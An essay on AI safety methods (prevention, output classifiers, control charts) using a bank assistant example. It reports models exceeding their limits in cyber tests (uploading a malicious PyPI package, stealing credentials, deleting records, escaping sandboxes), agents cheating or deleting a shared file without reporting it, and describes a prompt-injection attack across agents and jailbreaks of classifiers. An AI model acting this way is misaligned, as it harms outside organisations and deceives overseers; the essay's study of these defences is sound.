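CaMeL makes agents less useful, because the privileged model has to plan the whole task before it sees any data. It can't look at a tool's reply to work out the format, as an ordinary agent can, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of every reply to the tool descriptions. Even then, CaMeL reduced the success rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

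In return, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2% across the 949 test cases with hidden instructions that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on each model. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a bank that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would give up some completed tasks for no gain that this test could measure. Protection against attacks outside the test may still be worth having, because attackers who adapt their methods to the target have had some success against every leading model in large red-teaming exercises.

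The remaining 0.2% came from a gap between agents. Both tests used teams of agents, each with its own CaMeL. In a demonstration, a user asked such a team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not affect the agent that read the database or the agent that coordinated the work. But the coordinator copied the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated any message from the coordinator as a request from its user, so it sent the email to the outside address.

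Each agent had worked as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more such agents has this weakness if a tool brings in untrusted data. They fixed it by making agents pass data to each other through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. After this change, no attack succeeded, but the average success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points. A bank that connected two secure assistants would therefore also have to secure the connection between them.

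### Proving that software cannot fail

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter working correctly, just as a limit on refunds depends on the code that enforces it. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out whole classes of bugs in such code. Until recently it was too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

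Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The project described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) started from the fuzz tests that come with many open-source libraries. These small programs inspect a library by feeding it random data to see whether it crashes. The project's software turned each fuzz test into a theorem stating that the compiled program does not crash on any input below a set size. A Claude agent wrote the proof, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified it. If the agent found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version safe. An agent could cheat by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, so that it could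 not crash. To discourage this, the project penalised and audited patches.

The agent produced proofs for 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test one by one.

A file of 64 MB or more could still crash a verified program. The project could raise this limit, but the agent would have to redo the proof. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a type of processor less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

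Lim and colleagues raise a more serious objection. A fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Their example is a small invented library that lets a program read stored data in pieces. The library should limit each request to the data that remains unread, but a bug makes it use the total size instead. The fuzz test reads only once, from the beginning, where the two limits are equal, so the proof succeeds. But if the data is 64 bytes long and another program asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second request, and the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

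Lim and colleagues want to replace fuzz tests with programs that can call a library's functions in any legal order. They have published such programs for 29 libraries and invited others to prove them safe, which is harder because the proof has to handle call sequences of any length.

Some supporters of formal verification hope that it will replace human review of AI-written code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. It would not matter if the model wrote nonsense, because the proof checker would reject an invalid proof. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, argues that AI could let defenders prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them.

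Kleppmann's proposal combines prevention with inspection. The proof rules out a failure before anyone runs the program, but the proof checker inspects what the model has written and blocks it if the proof is invalid. The checker is unusually reliable because the rules of proof are exact. The bank could prove that its refund software never pays more than £100 at a time, but it could not prove that a particular customer deserves £60.

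### Restricting who may use a capability

The same request can be welcome from one person and dangerous from another. An engineer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may use the same words to ask a model to find the program's flaws. A developer can deal with this by deciding in advance who may make such requests.

Anthropic took a preventive approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which restricted its model Claude Mythos to security researchers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. By June, it had extended the project to roughly 150 organisations, according to flyingpenguin's critical review, *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also lets approved security professionals use its models for legitimate work.

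Claude Mythos found flaws in open-source software faster than the volunteers and companies who maintain it could fix them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic described this imbalance as a major challenge. If attackers had got the model at the same time as defenders, they could have exploited flaws that hadn't been fixed yet, which suggests that defenders might need a head start.

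O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biology. A developer could filter risky material out of a model's training data and keep it in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. The filtered model's ability to use text from its prompt would then be an advantage.

Vetting people is also a kind of inspection, so it may approve someone who means harm or turn away an honest researcher who has no employer to vouch for her. Someone who steals an approved account also gets its privileges.

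The restriction also does little good if attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. flyingpenguin argues that cheap public models can reproduce the results Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. It also complains that Anthropic published too little for outsiders to verify its claims, which makes it hard to tell how much capability the restriction withholds. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, restricting a leading model gives defenders months to prepare before others can download a comparable one.

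### Naming the failure in advance

These methods require someone to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test as their definition of dangerous knowledge and acknowledged that a real developer would face many grey areas. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on data, partly because any choice would have been arbitrary.

Even in formal proof, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*, a proof checker can't verify whether the specification describes what people want, or whether the mathematical model of a program matches the real one. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expertise, but they support the point with published tests. In one, language models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all were grammatically correct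 but scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

Tolmach and Klaus also give an example from arithmetic. A test contained the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). An AI system translated the statement into formal language and added the condition that x is a natural number, such as 0, 1 or 2. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The bank could make the same mistake. If its mathematical model of the refund software could not represent a refund above £100, the bank could prove that a manager approves every such refund, whatever the real software did.

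Supporters of prevention have a good answer to part of this objection, which is that a designer can sometimes list the permitted actions and block everything else, instead of listing the failures. CaMeL stops a hidden instruction to change an address without any description of that attack, because the plan does not include changing an address. This works where the permitted actions are few and easy to define, but it is of little use for the wording of a reply, because a customer might need to hear almost anything. A person who reads the bank's logs has an advantage with that kind of output, since she may notice something odd that nobody had thought to forbid.

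### When the barrier is missing

Even a well-specified barrier helps only if it is in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to attack a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, as is normal in such tests.

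In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

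The open internet connection went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. It had found the other three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It later extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Inspection therefore revealed that the barrier had failed, but only after the models had attacked organisations.

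Defenders of prevention can reply that these incidents show what happens without it. Anthropic believes none of them would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and according to TechSpot, the company called them a "failure of operational security". McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, draws a similar lesson from them and from an earlier incident at OpenAI. He sees a containment problem, to which decades-old security principles still apply. A simple test, which Shingo would have called source inspection, could also have exposed the fault. Before each run, software inside the environment would try to reach a public website, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

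This reply deals well with an open connection, but a barrier can fail in other ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. McKerchar writes that OpenAI's agent then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sometimes the people in charge give a model access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

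Anthropic later put more blame on the models. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think that their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary. Its researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, but this did not meaningfully change the model's behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that secure infrastructure will always be one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail.

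A supporter of prevention could accept this and respond that better training also prevents bad outputs at their source. There is some evidence that it helps. Anthropic found that additional alignment training, which aims to improve a model's conduct, reduced the biased reasoning behind the incidents. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Without a known cause, developers can't be sure that further training will remove the problem.

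## The case for inspecting what the model produces

A check on a model's output can work even when nobody knows why the model misbehaves. A bank's scan of its model's replies will catch a stranger's account number whether faulty training, a hidden instruction or a simple mix-up put it there. Supporters of inspection also argue that harm hidden in a prompt is often visible in the reply, that software can check every reply as thoroughly as the first, and that a separate check does not depend on the model behaving as intended.

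### Judging the answer instead of the question

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how the bank chooses which refunds to check. She may be annoyed that her refund is late, or she may be planning fraud. A prompt filter has to treat both cases alike, but the replies are easier to judge. "We hold some refunds for up to two days" helps an honest customer and gives a fraudster almost nothing, while a list of the refund amounts that the bank doesn't check is dangerous whoever receives it.

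OpenAI introduced a training method based on this idea, called safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

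During this training, the model writes an answer and two other models score it between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for compliance with the safety rules (s). The reward is the product, r = h × s. Suppose the request is dangerous. A full answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the operational details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give answers like it. Because s can be a fraction, a borderline answer is penalized less than a seriously unsafe one.

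To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe and 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other answer in 30%.

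The new method also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new method may not explain the whole improvement.

Safe-completion training still takes some account of intent. If a user says outright that he wants to blow up a building, the rules require the model to refuse even general information. The method is also a form of preventive gating, because the training ends before any customer writes in. Like inspection, it is based on judging the answer, but it relies on the model that writes the answer to do the judging.

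### A check outside the model

Relying on the model's training alone is a weakness when someone has jailbroken the model, which means prompting it in a way that gets around its safeguards. A separate classifier can still block the output, because it does not have to obey the user or be helpful. An attacker can try to write something that the classifier will misjudge, but then has to defeat both models at once.

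In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much classifiers reduce harmful replies, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to extract information about weapons from a Claude model. A version with no safety training gave substantial harmful detail in about 16% of cases, and safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Both figures are low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. A classifier on the prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the replies cut it to 0.5%.

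These figures are clearer evidence for separate checks than for output inspection. The prompt classifier, which is a preventive gate if it finishes running before the model replies, achieved most of the reduction. The team did not report results for the reply classifier alone, so it may have caught many of the same cases.

A separate check is also easier to change. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that training the main model to resist jailbreaks risks side effects on its other work and makes later repairs harder. The bank could replace its reply scanner overnight without changing how the assistant handles ordinary questions.

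### Stopping a reply halfway

Sharma and colleagues named their classifiers after a "constitution", a written list of acceptable and unacceptable kinds of content. A language model writes example prompts and replies for each item on the list. The developers then translate and reword these examples and train the classifiers on the results, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

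After every token, the reply classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply if this score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the bank's assistant is about to reveal another customer's details. The score might be 0.02 after "Your refund is on its way", 0.40 after "The other account belongs to", and 0.85 after a first name. The customer would see an unfinished sentence but no surname or account number.

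The system stops a reply as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold. Early in training, the developers compare each token's score with the correct verdict on the whole reply. They then gradually switch to comparing the highest score so far with that verdict, because the highest score determines whether the system stops the reply.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not a practical product. The team traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which had sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier correctly flagged the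 reply.

An improved version was much more practical. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the work, it reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant rise of 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The system withstood attacks for five days, after which four people obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

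### Reading the prompt and the reply together

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and the reply classifier did not see the prompt. It could therefore miss replies that are harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, she does" reveals private information if a bank customer has just asked whether her neighbour has an account there.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers could exploit this gap. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then, as the model writes, judges each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before. It needed no special training because their existing prompt classifier did the job well. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, since a larger model now had to read the replies as well as the prompts.

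### Saving the expensive check for suspicious cases

The team then reduced the cost with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to stop the reply. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. Together, the cascade, newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier cost.

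A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal unless the second stage also flags the exchange. Developers can therefore set the first stage to flag generously. It still has to catch harmful exchanges reliably, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first one flags.

### Reading the model's internal state

The final system uses an activation probe as its first stage. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a learned constant, the raw score is

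z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b.

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

Scores for single tokens are unreliable, because one odd word can cause a spike. The team therefore trained the probe on the average score over a window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

Averaging the probe's scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of about −1.4 gives 20%. If 12 of the 16 tokens score 3 and the other four score −2, the average is 1.75 and the probability is 85%. When the probe is in use, the system replaces the fixed window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

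Another difficulty is that the labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may become dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, since half of the replies that contain it are labelled "harmful". The team instead weighted the error at each position by e^(z̄_t/τ), divided by the sum of that quantity over all positions, with τ set to 1. Positions with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can give the opening paragraph a low score with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply still brings a heavy penalty, which is appropriate if one alarm can end a reply.

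The probe needs very little extra compute because it reuses computations the model has already done. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

But a probe is less separate from the model than an external classifier is. The earlier study of classifiers that use little compute warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they read the internal state of the model the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, argues instead that internal states are much harder to manipulate than the final output. Red-teaming of the final system gives some support to this view, since an exchange that the probe passes gets no further check.

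In that system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For these exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's.

### What the red-teaming found

Paid testers attacked all four systems, again with questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a serious failure each time an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

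| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute | Serious failures | Queries by testers | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
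| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The failures also became harder to find and less complete. Four attacks on the old pair of classifiers drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Red-teamers found one serious failure in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. It took 30 hours to find and did not yield answers to all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

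The comparison between the first two rows is weak evidence for exchange classifiers because the counts are small. At the old system's failure rate, testers would have found about four serious failures in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The last three systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, where the old rate would have produced about 19, so some improvement is likely. The reduction in compute is far too large to be due to chance.

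The comparison isn't clean either. The systems guarded different models, though the team thinks this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems. All the authors work at Anthropic, which sells the models these classifiers protect. Expert testers working outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

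The hours people spend trying to break a system may also be a poor guide to how long it will withstand attack. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built an automated attacker and tested it on three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons, using eight questions on each. In all 24 combinations, the attacker matched or beat the best human submission within 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had lasted weeks or months.

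The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the team's own version of the old system. Anthropic describes a larger drop of 87%, which compares the final rate with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. All of these rates cover traffic as a whole, so they include any refusals that were correct.

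Classifiers also protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The mistake resembles the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, except that the missing safeguard here was inspection.

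### People and software as inspectors of an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows a direct comparison between human and automated inspectors. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier decides instead. By August, when Anthropic announced that this mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers, users were approving 97% of requests.

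A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people catch the dangerous ones. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, the testers caught six.

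The decline over a session fits the research on factory inspectors. The gap between people and software may be smaller in real work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its users less often.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

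### How the classifier approves an action

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. A classifier, itself a Claude model, checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing whether the classifier judges a deletion safe, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it.

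Like the cascade for chat, the classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted a dangerous action its user had not authorised.

| | False rejection rate | Miss rate |
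|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. A false alarm does little harm because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user. The miss rate is more worrying and less certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

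In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not, and examined the 253 changes the agent tried to make. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous changes. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do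 not consider the two results contradictory.

The classifier's miss rate was 11%, 17% or 81%, depending on the cases in the test. It does well when a command is plainly dangerous but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. To learn how it would perform in their own company, buyers need to test it on requests from their own staff.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test by Ji and colleagues, without retraining the agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and recommended improvements. Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

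The bank could not copy this design unchanged. In Claude Code, the user usually owns the work at risk, so it makes sense to check whether she authorised an action. The bank's customer may be the fraudster, and her request for £60 doesn't show that she is owed it. The bank's classifier would have to compare the refund with the bank's policy and the charges on the account. Those records are tool results, which auto mode withholds from its classifier to protect it from hidden instructions. The bank would need to supply them to the classifier directly from its database, so that the assistant could not rewrite them.

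### When an action cannot be undone

The main objection to output inspection is that the damage may be permanent by the time anyone checks the output. An agent can delete a database or send money abroad in less than a second.

Supporters can reply that a blocking check reads an agent's tool call before other software runs it. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

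The argument is weaker when the user sees the text as the model writes it. Stopping a long set of dangerous instructions halfway may keep most of the useful detail from the user, but an account number is only a few tokens long and may appear in full before the scan catches it. The bank would do better to hold each reply until the scan is complete and accept a short delay.

It also assumes that the harm is visible at the time of the check. Each of fifty £100 refunds may look ordinary, and an agent's change to a file may look harmless until another program runs the file overnight. Anthropic's roadmap says that stopping organised misuse takes more than blocking single outputs, and can require investigating patterns across many users.

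A blocking check misses some actions it should stop. A miss rate of 17% may be tolerable when a mistake wastes an hour's work, but not when it could destroy a company's only copy of its records. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has also designated some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, as ones the classifier should never approve. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave auto mode.

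## The case for using inspection to correct the process

Blocking a bad refund saves the bank money once, but finding out why the assistant tried to issue it may prevent hundreds more. Supporters of the third view argue that the rate of bad outputs depends on the process, which for an AI system includes the model, its instructions, its tools and customers' requests. Sorting good outputs from bad does not change that rate. On this view, inspection is worthwhile mainly because it shows when the rate has changed and where to look for the reason, which is what Shingo meant by informative inspection.

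### How much models differ

If the rate of misbehavior depends on the process, different models given the same work should misbehave at different rates, and they do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

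OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company also differ, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Switching models can therefore reduce cheating more than adding a monitor. If a monitor caught 83% of the cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would still miss cheating in 10.7% of runs, about 13 times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra without a monitor. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't predict how often a model would cheat in a bank. But they suggest that a buyer should compare models before paying for checks.

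A developer can also change a model's rate of misbehavior from one version to the next. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Part of the drop may be an effect of the test, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

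Operators can't retrain the model, but they control its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when warned. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web for published solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. An operator who tightened the instructions and then counted only web searches would overestimate the improvement.

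### Ordinary and special causes

An operator who wants to correct a process first has to know whether it has changed. Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality in the American telephone industry, proposed the control chart for this purpose in a one-page memo in 1924.

Shewhart started from the fact that every process varies. Common causes act all the time and produce a steady spread of results. At the bank, these might include vague requests and randomness in how a language model picks its words. Special causes, such as a faulty policy document that someone uploaded, act only at certain times or on part of the output. A process with only common causes is "in control", which means that it is predictable. Such a process can still perform badly, as when an assistant mishandles one exchange in 500, month after month.

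If there is a special cause, staff should find out what changed. If there are only ordinary causes, asking why Tuesday had 23 bad exchanges and Monday had 18 is a waste of time. The number will fall only if somebody changes the process as a whole.

Treating ordinary variation as if it had a special cause can make matters worse, a mistake that Deming called tampering. Suppose a machine's results vary randomly around a target with variance σ², and after each result the operator shifts the setting by the size of the last error in the opposite direction. Each result then misses the target by its own random error minus the previous one, so the variance doubles to 2σ² and the standard deviation grows by about 41%. A bank that rewrites its assistant's instructions after every complaint runs a similar risk, though the effect is harder to calculate for a prompt.

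### A control chart for the bank

Suppose the bank grades 10,000 exchanges a day and finds, over several uneventful weeks, that an average of 0.2% are bad. It plots each day's rate on a chart with a line at the average, p, and a limit on either side at

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of exchanges graded. The square root is the standard deviation (sigma) of the daily rate, so these are three-sigma limits. Here it is √(0.002 × 0.998/10,000), or about 0.045%, which puts the limits at about 0.07% and 0.33%. The average day has 20 bad exchanges. If a day has 34 or more, staff look for a special cause. They should also investigate a day with six or fewer, because either the assistant has improved or the grading has broken down.

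| True rate of bad exchanges | Average number a day | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% (no change) | 20 | 0.3% |
| 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.30% | 30 | 26% |
| 0.40% | 40 | 85% |

The chart would therefore reveal a doubling within two days about 98% of the time. A rise from 0.2% to 0.25% would take 20 days on average to detect, and by then the assistant would have mishandled about 100 more of the graded exchanges than usual. To detect small, lasting shifts, engineers use cumulative sum charts, which add up each day's deviation from the average so that a run of slightly bad days eventually stands out.

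Three-sigma limits can also help to interpret differences between models. The UK AI Security Institute gave five models 475 runs each on hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The average is 11.0%, and limits calculated as above are 6.7% and 15.3%, so all five models fall inside them. Three sigma is a cautious standard, though, and a single statistical test of all five rates suggests that chance alone would produce a spread this wide only about 1% of the time. Some of the difference is therefore probably real, but a developer who wanted to reduce cheating would gain more by addressing what the five models have in common than what is peculiar to GPT-5.4.

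According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. They suspect the common factor is the techniques developers use to train and align models.

### Errors in the grading

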